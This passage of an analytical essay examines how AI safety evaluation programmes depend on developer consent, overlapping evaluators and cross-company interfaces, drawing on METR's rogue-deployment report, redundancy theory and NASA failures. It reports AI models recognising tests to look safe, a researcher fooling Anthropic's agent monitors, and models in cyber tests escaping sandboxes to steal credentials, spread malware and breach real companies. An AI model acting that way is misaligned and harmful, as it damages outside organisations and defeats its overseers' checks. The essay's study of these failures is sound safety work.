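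Early agreements can start what Bowen calls a bandwagon. A company may be more willing to share its data once a rival has done so, which means the partners' decisions are no longer independent. At the extreme, every partner copies the first one, and the chance of getting all 70 clearances is the same as the chance of getting one. If each clearance has a 0.80 chance, the overall chance is one in six million when decisions are independent and four in five when every partner copies the first. The partners' influence on one another therefore matters more to the result than the number of clearances. Alexander suggests that successful programmes may even require organisations to depend on one another, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson most readers would draw from Oakland.

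Cutting the policy down differs from the other tactics because it changes what the partners agree to. The formula counts a programme that gets all its clearances this way as a success, even though it may no longer serve its original purpose. This is a serious risk for safety tests, because a developer might readily accept an evaluation that excludes its most capable model.

Seeking many agreements slows a programme even when every partner eventually agrees. If each request takes two weeks and requests are made one at a time, 70 requests take 140 weeks. If each request has a 0.80 chance of approval and each clearance can be requested up to three times, a programme that succeeds needs about 86 requests on average, which take more than three years. Refusals account for only about seven months of that time, and the rest comes from the number of clearances. Asking partners in parallel would shorten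 the wait, as long as no request depends on the answer to another. AI evaluators have much less time than that. SecureBio's whole test of GPT-6 Astra took less than the two weeks assumed here for a single approval.

### Four companies and one report

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR tried to learn whether AI agents working inside the companies that built them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. This required the consent of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No law obliged them to take part, and there was no template to follow. The process, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), went roughly as follows:

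1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.
2. Each company also supplied confidential information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the work was progressing.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose.
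5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report in May, about nine weeks after that period ended. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. Nine weeks is quick for a report on four companies, but by then the companies might already have replaced the systems it covered.

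On a rough count, METR needed three clearances from each of the four companies: to give access, supply information and allow disclosure. If each clearance had an independent probability *p* of 0.95, all 12 would have been granted about 54% of the time. At 0.90, the figure falls to about 28%. These values of *p* are invented, like the ones for Oakland. A company's first yes probably also made its later ones more likely, because its staff had already put work into the project.

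METR avoided much of this risk by letting any company leave silently, for any reason, until that company had approved the use of its confidential information. If one had refused, METR would have lost that participant but could still have published the rest of the report. If each company had an independent 80% chance of staying to the end, all four would have stayed 41% of the time, at least three 82% of the time, and at least one nearly always, so METR could almost certainly have published some kind of report.

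The rule that let companies withdraw without the public learning they had taken part also weakened what a finished report could show. A company that expected an embarrassing result had the most reason to leave, and its absence would have made the industry look safer than it is. All four companies stayed, so this did not happen in the pilot, but the rule could do more harm if METR repeats the exercise with less willing companies.

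METR lists its other concessions. Companies could remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of interesting supporting details. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to removals, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

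METR stands by its conclusions, and the concessions may have made little difference to what readers learned from the central finding about rogue deployments. The lack of comparisons between companies matters more. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, and a customer or regulator would want to know whose was the worst. If an evaluator publishes a ranking, the company at the bottom has a reason to refuse next time. As long as participation is voluntary, METR has to weigh each unfavourable comparison against its chance of being given access again.

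In return, METR got more direct access and more editorial independence than in its earlier work with companies. METR argues that this breadth of evidence let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. It also needed one fewer clearance, because the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received the draft only as notice, though METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. A month later, however, OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's account of the GPT-5.6 Sol test.

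Some of the evidence came from an arrangement that needed only one company's agreement. An Anthropic employee had separately invited METR to test the software that the company uses to monitor its agents, and a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic doing so. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost at once. METR might have waited a long time for this kind of evidence if four companies had needed to agree.

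### Needing fewer clearances

METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants such assessments to become regular across the industry. If no clearances carry over from one round to the next, four rounds with the same four companies would need 48 of them. Even if each clearance had a 0.99 chance of being granted, the chance of completing all four rounds in full would be 62%.

A standing agreement settles access and information once for all later rounds. The programme would need eight clearances at the start and four for disclosure in each of the four rounds, 24 in all, and the chance of success would rise to 79%. The American testing centre already works under such agreements. However, the partners must set terms for models that don't exist yet, and the centre has had to revise two of its agreements. A company may also hesitate longer over an open-ended commitment than over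 a single test, and its refusal would block every round.

Standard contracts would save each evaluator from negotiating the same points with each developer, which would most help small evaluators without lawyers. But whoever drafts the standard text decides the terms for everyone. If OpenAI's requirement of written approval before publication became the industry's standard, every test would need a clearance that METR managed to remove from its pilot. If all developers must accept the text, its terms will also tend towards what the most reluctant developer will sign. A coordinating body could negotiate for many evaluators at once, but the programme would then need that body's agreement too.

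Default access would do the most to reduce the need for agreement. An approved evaluator would get access to each new model unless the developer objected, with reasons, before a deadline. A slow reply would no longer delay the test, and there would be a record of any refusal. However, developers would have less control over who can use an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards off. The containment failures at UK AISI and Irregular showed that this risk is real. Developers would also have to agree to default access unless a law imposed it.

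Some clearances are worth the delay. When a developer's security staff check a test environment before anyone switches off a model's safeguards, they may prevent an escape. Dropping this check to save a week makes the test more likely to happen but less likely to be safe. Programmes that want fewer clearances could start by removing the developer's right to approve an evaluator's conclusions. That right does not prevent escapes, and a check for confidential material can protect trade secrets without it.

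## When several evaluators miss the same hazard

Each extra check takes time and needs somebody's agreement, so the people running a programme should know how much it adds. If two evaluators test a model for the same hazard and one overlooks it, the other may still find it. The second evaluator adds less if it tends to overlook the same things as the first.

### The case for overlap

Martin Landau, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued that duplication in government, which reformers usually treat as waste, protects against error. He took the idea from engineering, where a redundant system has more than one way to do a job and fails only if all of them fail. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor explained it with car brakes, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If each of two brake circuits fails one time in ten,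 and a fault in one doesn't affect the other, both fail together one time in 100. A third circuit makes that one time in 1,000. The same multiplication lowers the chance that a hazard gets past every check in a programme, though it also lowers the chance that a programme needing 70 clearances gets them all.

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, applied the argument to NASA. During the Apollo programme, NASA developed alternative designs in parallel and tested them independently, and a unit outside the normal chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including launches. For the space shuttle, NASA managed the programme to meet a budget and cut parallel development and testing. Landau and Chisholm believe that this change virtually guaranteed the loss of *Challenger*. They put the cost of the disaster at $3.2 billion or more and doubt that the missing checks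 would have cost as much.

They were explaining a disaster that had already happened, and two programmes are too few to separate the effect of redundancy from that of money or leadership. Three Apollo astronauts also died in a ground fire in 1967. The authors accept that spending on reliability stops paying for itself at some point, but they think few organisations reach it.

### Who can stop a release

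An organisation can wrongly go ahead or wrongly hold back. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both mistakes. He distinguished checks in series, where a proposal must pass every one, from checks in parallel, where passing any one is enough. If AI evaluators worked in series, any one of them could stop a model's release. They would let through fewer hazardous models but hold up more safe ones.

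Suppose three evaluators test models for the same hazard and make mistakes independently of one another. Each misses the hazard in 20% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of the models that don't.

| Rule for stopping a release | Hazardous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator works alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can stop it | 0.8% | 27% |
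| Two of three must agree to stop it | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to stop it | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Under the second rule, a hazardous model is released only if all three evaluators miss the hazard, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But a safe model is released only if all three raise no alarm, which happens 73% of the time. The last rule is much worse at stopping hazards than a single evaluator. A developer that commissioned three reports and relied on the most favourable would in effect be using this rule.

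Whether false stops are acceptable also depends on how rare the hazard is. Suppose that 50 models in 1,000 are hazardous. Compared with one evaluator, three evaluators who can each stop a release catch about ten more hazardous models and stop about 162 more safe ones, or about 17 for every extra hazardous model caught. Developers might accept that if an alarm meant a few more days of testing, but they would be unlikely to accept it if an alarm meant cancelling the model. A programme could let any one evaluator trigger further testing but require more of them to agree before blocking a release. Nearly all outside evaluators now have no power to do either, so the developer chooses the rule for acting on alarms and can change it after seeing the results.

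### Misses with a common cause

The figure of 0.8% is only as good as the assumption of independence. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several supposedly separate checks at once. Suppose that a share *b* of each evaluator's misses comes from such faults and that the rest are independent. If each evaluator misses a hazard with probability *q*, the chance that all three miss it is roughly:

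joint misses ≈ *bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)³

The term *bq* covers the faults that defeat everyone together. The other term covers three separate misses that happen to coincide. With *q* at 0.2, the formula gives these chances that every evaluator misses the hazard:

| Evaluators | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.0% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| Three | 0.8% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Four | 0.2% | 2.1% | 6.0% |

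When 30% of misses have a common cause, three evaluators together miss almost eight times as many hazards as independent ones would. A fourth evaluator barely lowers the share of hazards missed, and even 100 evaluators couldn't bring it below 6%, the value of *bq*. If any evaluator can stop a release and false alarms are independent, the fourth also raises the share of safe models stopped from 27% to 34%. Keeping three evaluators and lowering *b* from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce missed hazards by more than ten times as much as adding the fourth.

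These values of *q* and *b* are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers often multiply low failure probabilities that have only been asserted, sometimes by the part's manufacturer, and that the small result gives a false sense of control. Don Norman, a design researcher, recalls the case of the DC-10 airliner in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The plane had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, with separate pumps and fluid, and its makers thought the three could not all fail together. But the lines ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut all three.

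### How extra checks can backfire

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied near misses with nuclear weapons, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He identified three ways redundancy can backfire: an added part can bring down the whole system, people can leave the work to one another, and people who feel protected can take more risks.

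Aircraft engines show how adding parts can add danger. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine failed on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate used here to simplify the arithmetic, an aircraft with one engine would crash on 10% of flights, one with two on 8.2%, and one with three on 11.5%. Two engines are also safest at realistic failure rates. According to Sagan, Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

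The added part can also destroy what it was meant to back up. The United States once kept a B-52 flying over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, commanders could ask the crew whether an attack had destroyed it or only the communications had failed. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a blog post that borrows Sagan's title, points out that if the plane had hit the radar, commanders might have believed a nuclear attack had begun.

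Outside testing of AI carries a similar risk. Each new evaluator may need access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which creates another place from which the model could escape. If each test environment had a 2% chance of a serious breach, the chance of at least one breach across three environments would be nearly 6%. An evaluator that repeats others' tests would add to this risk and find little new.

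Sagan's second problem, social shirking, affects people but not engines, because people can know that they have backups. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Each pilot was supposed to identify the helicopters independently. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes how the second pilot couldn't see them clearly and said only that he saw two helicopters, and how each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly. Norman suspects something similar in the 2004 crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. He thinks fewer reviewers might have caught the fault, but he offers no evidence beyond the crash.

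The best number of guards depends heavily on how much each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's illustrative numbers, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Under that assumption, a force of two is best, at 84%, and a force of six is useless. Bunn then assumed instead that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. If the reduction is only 5%, effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there even as many more guards are added.

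Bunn found no public data that could show which curve is right. He also gave reasons why people might work better in a larger group. Guards are more likely to stand and fight, rather than run away, if they don't expect to be outgunned. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task. Similarly, an evaluator may find it easier to publish an alarming result if another evaluator has found it too.

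Whether agencies shirk also depends on what they want. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should work on one task. The agencies choose how much effort to put in, and they may disagree with the leader about policy. In the model, extra agencies are most useful when none of them shares the leader's aims. If even one does, they are less useful because the others can leave the work to it, and several agencies may then do worse than one alone.

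This result is awkward for AI evaluation, where many evaluators share the aim of preventing harm. If everybody knows that METR tests thoroughly for self-improvement, an evaluator with four days will sensibly spend them on something else. That is a good use of time as long as METR tests that particular model for self-improvement. Evaluators could reduce the danger of all missing the same hazard by telling one another before a test what they plan to leave out.

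Sagan's third problem is that people offset a safety improvement by taking more risks. He cites research finding that childproof aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting them away. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each joint in its boosters had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could affect the seals. Four senior managers there supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring, but the cold stiffened both rings.

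Sagan relies partly on later statements by a Thiokol manager, who had reason to make the decision sound sensible. Other explanations for the launch include pressure to keep to the schedule and the gradual acceptance of damaged seals. Sagan's explanation is compatible with Landau and Chisholm's. NASA could have cut too many of its spare reviewers and then trusted its spare seal too much. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer that ran fewer of its own tests, or released a model sooner, because outsiders were also testing it.

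*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) builds Sagan's three ideas into a computer simulation of a guard force. Adding guards raised security at first and then lowered it, because terrorists could more easily place someone inside the force. Shirking wasted resources and made this problem worse. Riskier behaviour did not lower security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it can't show how large the effects are, because it assumes that the organisation's capacity to supervise its guards stays fixed as their number grows.

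### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of what a second check achieves. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on children's wards and record how the nurses checked each dose. The researchers compared these records with the number and potential severity of errors.

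The nurses nearly always did the required second check, but rarely independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse had told the second something that could influence what she expected to find. Errors were no fewer and no less serious with primed checks than with a check by one nurse. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to. This could mean people check better when they choose to, perhaps because something about the dose worries them. But the study didn't randomly assign nurses to different kinds of check, so those who did voluntary checks may also have been more careful or less busy.

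*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If the medicines were otherwise similar, the second nurse caught only about 29% of the errors the first had missed. If a nurse checking alone missed one error in five, the formula for common causes would put *b* at about 0.7, far higher than the values in the table.

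Double-checks also fail in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have intercepted 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the step that contained the error but didn't recognise the error. A written record of the double-check would have looked the same in those cases as in successful ones.

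Evidence on whether double-checking by nurses reduces medication errors is thin. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite an earlier review that found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. In observational studies, nurses followed it for between about half and nearly all doses. Zhao and colleagues examined 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks when they were busy or interrupted, when no second nurse was available, or when the risk seemed low. They also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

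AI evaluators should have an advantage over nurses because they work for separate organisations, have days instead of minutes, and often design their own tests. However, they can be primed too. A developer usually provides a setup guide and may share its own results, as OpenAI did with METR, and an error in those results could mislead both organisations. An evaluator needs the setup guide at the start, but it could record its own results before seeing the developer's.

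### What AI evaluators share

A programme can have many evaluators without having overlapping checks. The outside tests of GPT-5, for example, covered four kinds of hazard. If a different evaluator tests for each hazard, each hazard gets only one outside check. If a model had all four hazards and each evaluator had an independent 20% chance of missing its own, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would go undetected. Dividing the work this way may be the best use of scarce specialists, but it covers more hazards without providing a second check on any of them.

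When several evaluators test for the same hazard and all miss it, the most worrying common cause is probably the model itself. GPT-5.5 often seemed to recognise Apollo's test. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could mislead every evaluator who relies only on its answers, even if each asks different questions.

All the evaluators also get access to the model from its developer, who decides which version to provide, whether to show the model's reasoning, and how many days to allow. If the developer accidentally provides a weaker version than the one it will release, every evaluator underestimates the hazard. UK AISI's experiments with larger budgets suggest that the same happens if none of the evaluators can afford enough tokens to bring out what the model can do. Evaluators with the same small budget will tend to agree, and a reader could easily mistake their agreement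 for confirmation.

Shared benchmarks and methods let people compare results from different organisations. But if a common benchmark leaves out a skill that an attacker needs, every evaluator who relies on it will overlook that skill. The common measurement methods that the international network of government institutes is developing have this drawback. A joint test that uses one method should count as one check, however many countries take part.

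Evaluators may also use AI models to read their logs, because agents can produce far more text than people have time to read. If several evaluators use the same model, they will all miss whatever it fails to flag. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators counted cheating, so a reader model that missed cheating could greatly change a result. The problem would be worse if the developer of the model under test had also trained the reader, since both models might have learned to treat the same behaviour as normal.

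Dependence on one supplier has already caused trouble at several developers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (eSecurity Planet, 2026), relaying CNBC's reporting, links the security firm Irregular to tests in which all three companies' models reached outside systems. These were containment failures, but if a shared supplier's tests were unable to detect a hazard, it could likewise go unnoticed in models from all three companies. Each company would be no more likely to miss the hazard than with separate suppliers, but the misses would tend to happen at the same time, exposing the public to several dangerous models at once.

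Shared funding can be a common cause of failure even when there is no technical fault. Evaluators who depend on the same few donors may all neglect a hazard that those donors don't consider important, and evaluators who depend on developers' fees may all be reluctant to press an unwelcome finding.

### Which differences help

The DC-10's hydraulic systems differed in several ways, but not in the way that mattered in the accident. Differences between evaluators likewise help only if they keep a single fault from making all of them miss the same hazard.

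| Difference between evaluators | Shared fault it guards against | Shared fault that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Questions that leaked into training or leave out a skill | A model that recognises tests |
| Kinds of evidence, such as answers, reasoning and records of ordinary use | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test | Limits that the developer puts on everyone's access |
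| Timing, such as during training and after release | A fault in one version of the model | The same mistaken idea of the hazard |
| Test environments and log-reading tools | A supplier's error or a reader's blind spot | Too small a budget for every test |
| Sources of funding | The same financial reason to avoid a topic or finding | Technical blind spots |

Evaluators are probably best protected against models that recognise tests when they use different kinds of evidence. For example, one evaluator could try to elicit a dangerous capability while another reads records of how the developer's own staff use the model. A model that behaved well in the test might still reveal the capability in ordinary work. The second evaluator would need much deeper access, which embedded evaluators are more likely to get, but if all the evaluators work inside the developer, they could come to share its assumptions.

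Partners could measure how independent they are. Bunn recommended learning about guard forces from mock attacks. In the same way, a developer could plant known hazards in test models and have several evaluators look for hazards without telling them what it had planted. If three evaluators each missed ten out of 50 planted hazards and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same hazard less than once on average. If all three missed the same three hazards, *b* would be roughly 0.3. The evaluators would have to believe that the exercise was a normal test, because people who expect a planted hazard will look harder. The planted hazards would also have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what real ones look like.

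When evaluators use different methods, their results are harder to compare, and each needs its own tools and expertise. But a programme with little money may still do better with fewer evaluators who work differently. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a hazard (*q* = 0.2). If 10% of misses have a common cause, two evaluators will both miss a hazard 5.2% of the time. If 30% do, four evaluators will all miss it 6.0% of the time. If any evaluator can stop a release, the two would also stop 19% of safe models, compared with 34% for the four.

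## How errors arise where one partner's work meets another's

Partners can each do their own work well and still fail together if one of them is wrong about what another has done. During cyber tests in the first half of 2026, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the test environments, which came from the contractor Irregular, could reach the internet. The models broke into the systems of real organisations. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 through a similar error.

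### Why people neglect the joins

Chip Heath and Nancy Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination Neglect*, argue that people who organise work think hard about how to divide it and much less about how to put the pieces back together. Managers split a task among specialists, who then try to perfect their own pieces even when the trouble lies in how the pieces fit. The specialists also communicate badly when they combine their work, because experts find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, and specialists in different fields use the same words for different things.

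In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap out well-known songs on a table and predict how often a listener would name the song. They predicted about half the time, but listeners named only three songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocking. Similarly, an engineer who writes "isolated environment" in a setup guide knows whether she means isolated from the internet or only from the company's own network, but may not notice that the reader can't tell.

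The work of fitting the parts together also grows faster than the number of parts. If every partner must fit its work to every other partner's, *k* partners have *k*(*k* − 1)/2 interfaces, so three partners have three, six have 15 and ten have 45. A programme in which each evaluator deals only with the developer has far fewer. In *The Team Scaling Fallacy*, Bradley Staats, Katherine Milkman and Craig Fox (2012) found that the larger the team, the more people underestimated the hours of labour a project would take. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments and the records of a software company.

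Heath and Staudenmayer built their theory from earlier psychology and business cases, and a simpler explanation will often fit the same facts. Partners may know that an interface needs work and leave it undone because nobody is paying for it. A checklist will help people who forgot the work, but people who had no time or budget for it need more of both.

### Accidents between companies

*What inter-organizational factors are related to risk of major accidents* (Milch, Laumann and Sætren, 2014) describes a Norwegian project on offshore drilling. The project's search for studies of safety across company boundaries had found only 15 articles at that point, although investigators had already linked the involvement of several companies to the Deepwater Horizon disaster and to a well-control incident on the Norwegian platform Gullfaks C, both in 2010.

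On a drilling rig, the operator and its contractors each bring a management system with its own procedures and job descriptions. Milch and colleagues point out that where these systems overlap, workers may be unsure whose rules to follow or who is responsible, and the companies' goals may conflict. Written procedures can't cover every task, so crews adjust them from day to day. An adjustment that makes sense to one company's crew may undermine something another company's crew relies on.

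In their 2016 review, *Interorganizational Complexity and Organizational Accident Risk*, Milch and Laumann sorted the sources of risk into economic pressure, disorganisation, diluted competence and differences between the organisations. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and accident investigations. It helps to identify how shared work goes wrong, but it can't show how often it does, or whether one large company would have done the same work more safely.

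*Coordinated Action in Multiteam Systems*, by Robert Davison, John Hollenbeck and colleagues (2012), suggests that whether more communication between partners helps depends on who communicates. They studied 233 groups in an exercise that combined features of a laboratory experiment and fieldwork. Each group consisted of three specialised six-person teams working towards a shared result. Direct coordination between members of different teams could make the whole group perform worse. Coordination through leaders and designated go-betweens helped, but only when it centred on the team whose work mattered most to the task.

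In *The Double-Edged Nature of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems* (2013), Klodiana Lanaj, Hollenbeck and colleagues studied groups of 14 people divided into teams. Teams that did their own planning showed more initiative and aimed higher, but they also took too many risks and coordinated poorly with the other teams. The harm outweighed the benefit.

These teams worked on one exercise under common leadership, which separate companies lack, so the results apply only loosely to AI tests run by several companies. They suggest that each partner in such a test should name one person to handle the interface with the others, and that these people should centre their discussions on the partner whose work is most critical. In a cyber test with the safeguards off, that is the partner running the environment, because little else separates the model from the outside world.

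### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, when it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft in Denver, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California navigated it. NASA's investigators explained the loss in the *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

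From time to time, the Mars Climate Orbiter fired small thrusters to keep its spinning stabiliser wheels within their limits, and each firing slightly changed its path. A Lockheed Martin program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for JPL's navigators. The program gave the impulse in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' software expected newton-seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of about 4.45.

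Each of these errors was tiny, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, and the errors built up over nine months. The navigators meant the spacecraft to pass about 226 kilometres above Mars. It came within about 57 kilometres, but needed to stay at least 80 kilometres up to survive.

JPL and Lockheed Martin's written interface specification called for metric units. The software didn't comply, and nobody tested it against the specification thoroughly enough to find out. For the first four months of the flight, other faults in the files kept the navigators from using them, so they worked from emails in which the contractor told them when the thrusters had fired. They began using the files in April 1999 and noticed within about a week that the numbers looked wrong.

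The navigators still had trouble working out what was wrong, because most of each push was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and their tracking was weakest in that direction. They raised their concerns informally instead of through the project's system for reporting anomalies, which would have required an answer. In the last week, their estimates of the closest approach fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres. The team discussed an extra course correction but decided against it. The navigators were also short of staff and didn't know the spacecraft well because they hadn't helped to develop it.

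The evidence of the error was split between the two partners. Lockheed Martin's engineers had the program, but the people trying to explain the spacecraft's drifting path were JPL's navigators, who hadn't written it. Someone with both kinds of evidence and a duty to explain the drift would probably have found the error in time, though this is easier to say after the loss, when investigators know which of many small oddities mattered.

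### AI tests with an open path to the internet

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 runs of such tests in which a model could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model entered real systems:

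- Claude Opus 4.7 entered one organisation's systems in four separate runs. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

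A later search found another case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January, but Anthropic discovered this only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The total is now four incidents in seven runs, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew about it. The two companies' accounts make it possible to tell what part each played.

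| | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | That the models had no internet access | That no real organisation used the fictional target's name |
| Controlled | The models, their safeguards and the statement that they had no internet access | The simulated networks, the fictional target and its name |
| Could see | Transcripts of the models' work | Logs from its test environments |
| Failed to check properly | Whether the machines could reach the internet, and what the models were doing during the runs | The same two things, and whether the name was in use |

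Neither account establishes whose staff left the connection open or whose job it was to check. Anthropic also uses the word "misconfiguration", which is a different error from a misunderstanding. In a misunderstanding, each company follows its own idea of what they agreed, whereas in a misconfiguration both agree that the internet should be off and somebody leaves it on by mistake. Partners can prevent a misunderstanding by writing down what they agreed, but they can find a misconfiguration only by testing the machine.

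The open connection was only part of the cause. In the Opus 4.7 runs and the research model's run, the model looked outside the simulation after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. Frenkel reports in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that Irregular sometimes sets impossible tasks on purpose and scores the techniques that a model tries. A broken or impossible task makes an open connection more dangerous, because a model that cannot succeed inside the simulation has more reason to look outside it. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

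The statement about internet access, which Anthropic included in the prompt, also did harm. The models had been told that nothing real was within reach, so when they found real systems, they mostly took them for part of the simulation. Mythos 5 noted that releasing its software would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic thinks the models might have acted differently if the prompt had disclosed the connection.

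### Four customers and one contractor

Three other developers have since described similar events in tests with Irregular. OpenAI reported that one of its models, which had also been told that it had no internet access, broke into a real website because its fictional target had the same name. The model found credentials there and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data. Meta's model also entered a real company with the same name as a fictitious one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and has promised a full retrospective.

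Google's models entered the systems of three companies in May. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, one company had the same name as the fictional target, and in the other two cases the model found other companies' login details while looking up that name. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* instead reports a clash of names in all three cases. Google says its model stopped each time, and the model reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

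Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* treats all the public disclosures as one issue from a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents used a different fictional scenario and only the Opus 4.7 case involved a real organisation's name. The two accounts can be consistent if "issue" means the open connection, but if it means the clash of names, Irregular has left two of Anthropic's incidents unexplained. Irregular also says it waited for all its relevant customers to comment before publishing in August, but Google did not confirm its case until September.

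Irregular's explanation of the name is also unclear. It blames the clash on a human oversight, says the real domain was not widely known, and recommends repeated checks because people register new domains all the time. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says these are three different causes. A better search at the start would have found the domain if it already existed when Irregular chose the name, but only a fresh check before each run would have helped if somebody registered it later. Woodward also objects that the post gives no dates or named owners for the fixes, so outsiders can't verify them.

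Nobody outside these companies can work out how many organisations the models entered. Irregular says different models targeted the same domain, so adding up the victims each developer reports could count one organisation several times.

The companies also disagree about how much the models' behaviour contributed. Irregular says the incidents show nothing notable about any specific model, because most frontier models would have found the site easy to break into. Because the model stopped, Google did not regard its cases as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it wrote that it had no warning from its pre-release audits that "misalignment of this severity was present".

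The open connection and the models' behaviour were both causes. Given the same kind of opening, Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real, while the research model and Google's model stopped, but only after they had broken into something. A well-behaved model would have limited the damage from the interface error, but it would still have intruded on the organisations' systems.

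### A written specification

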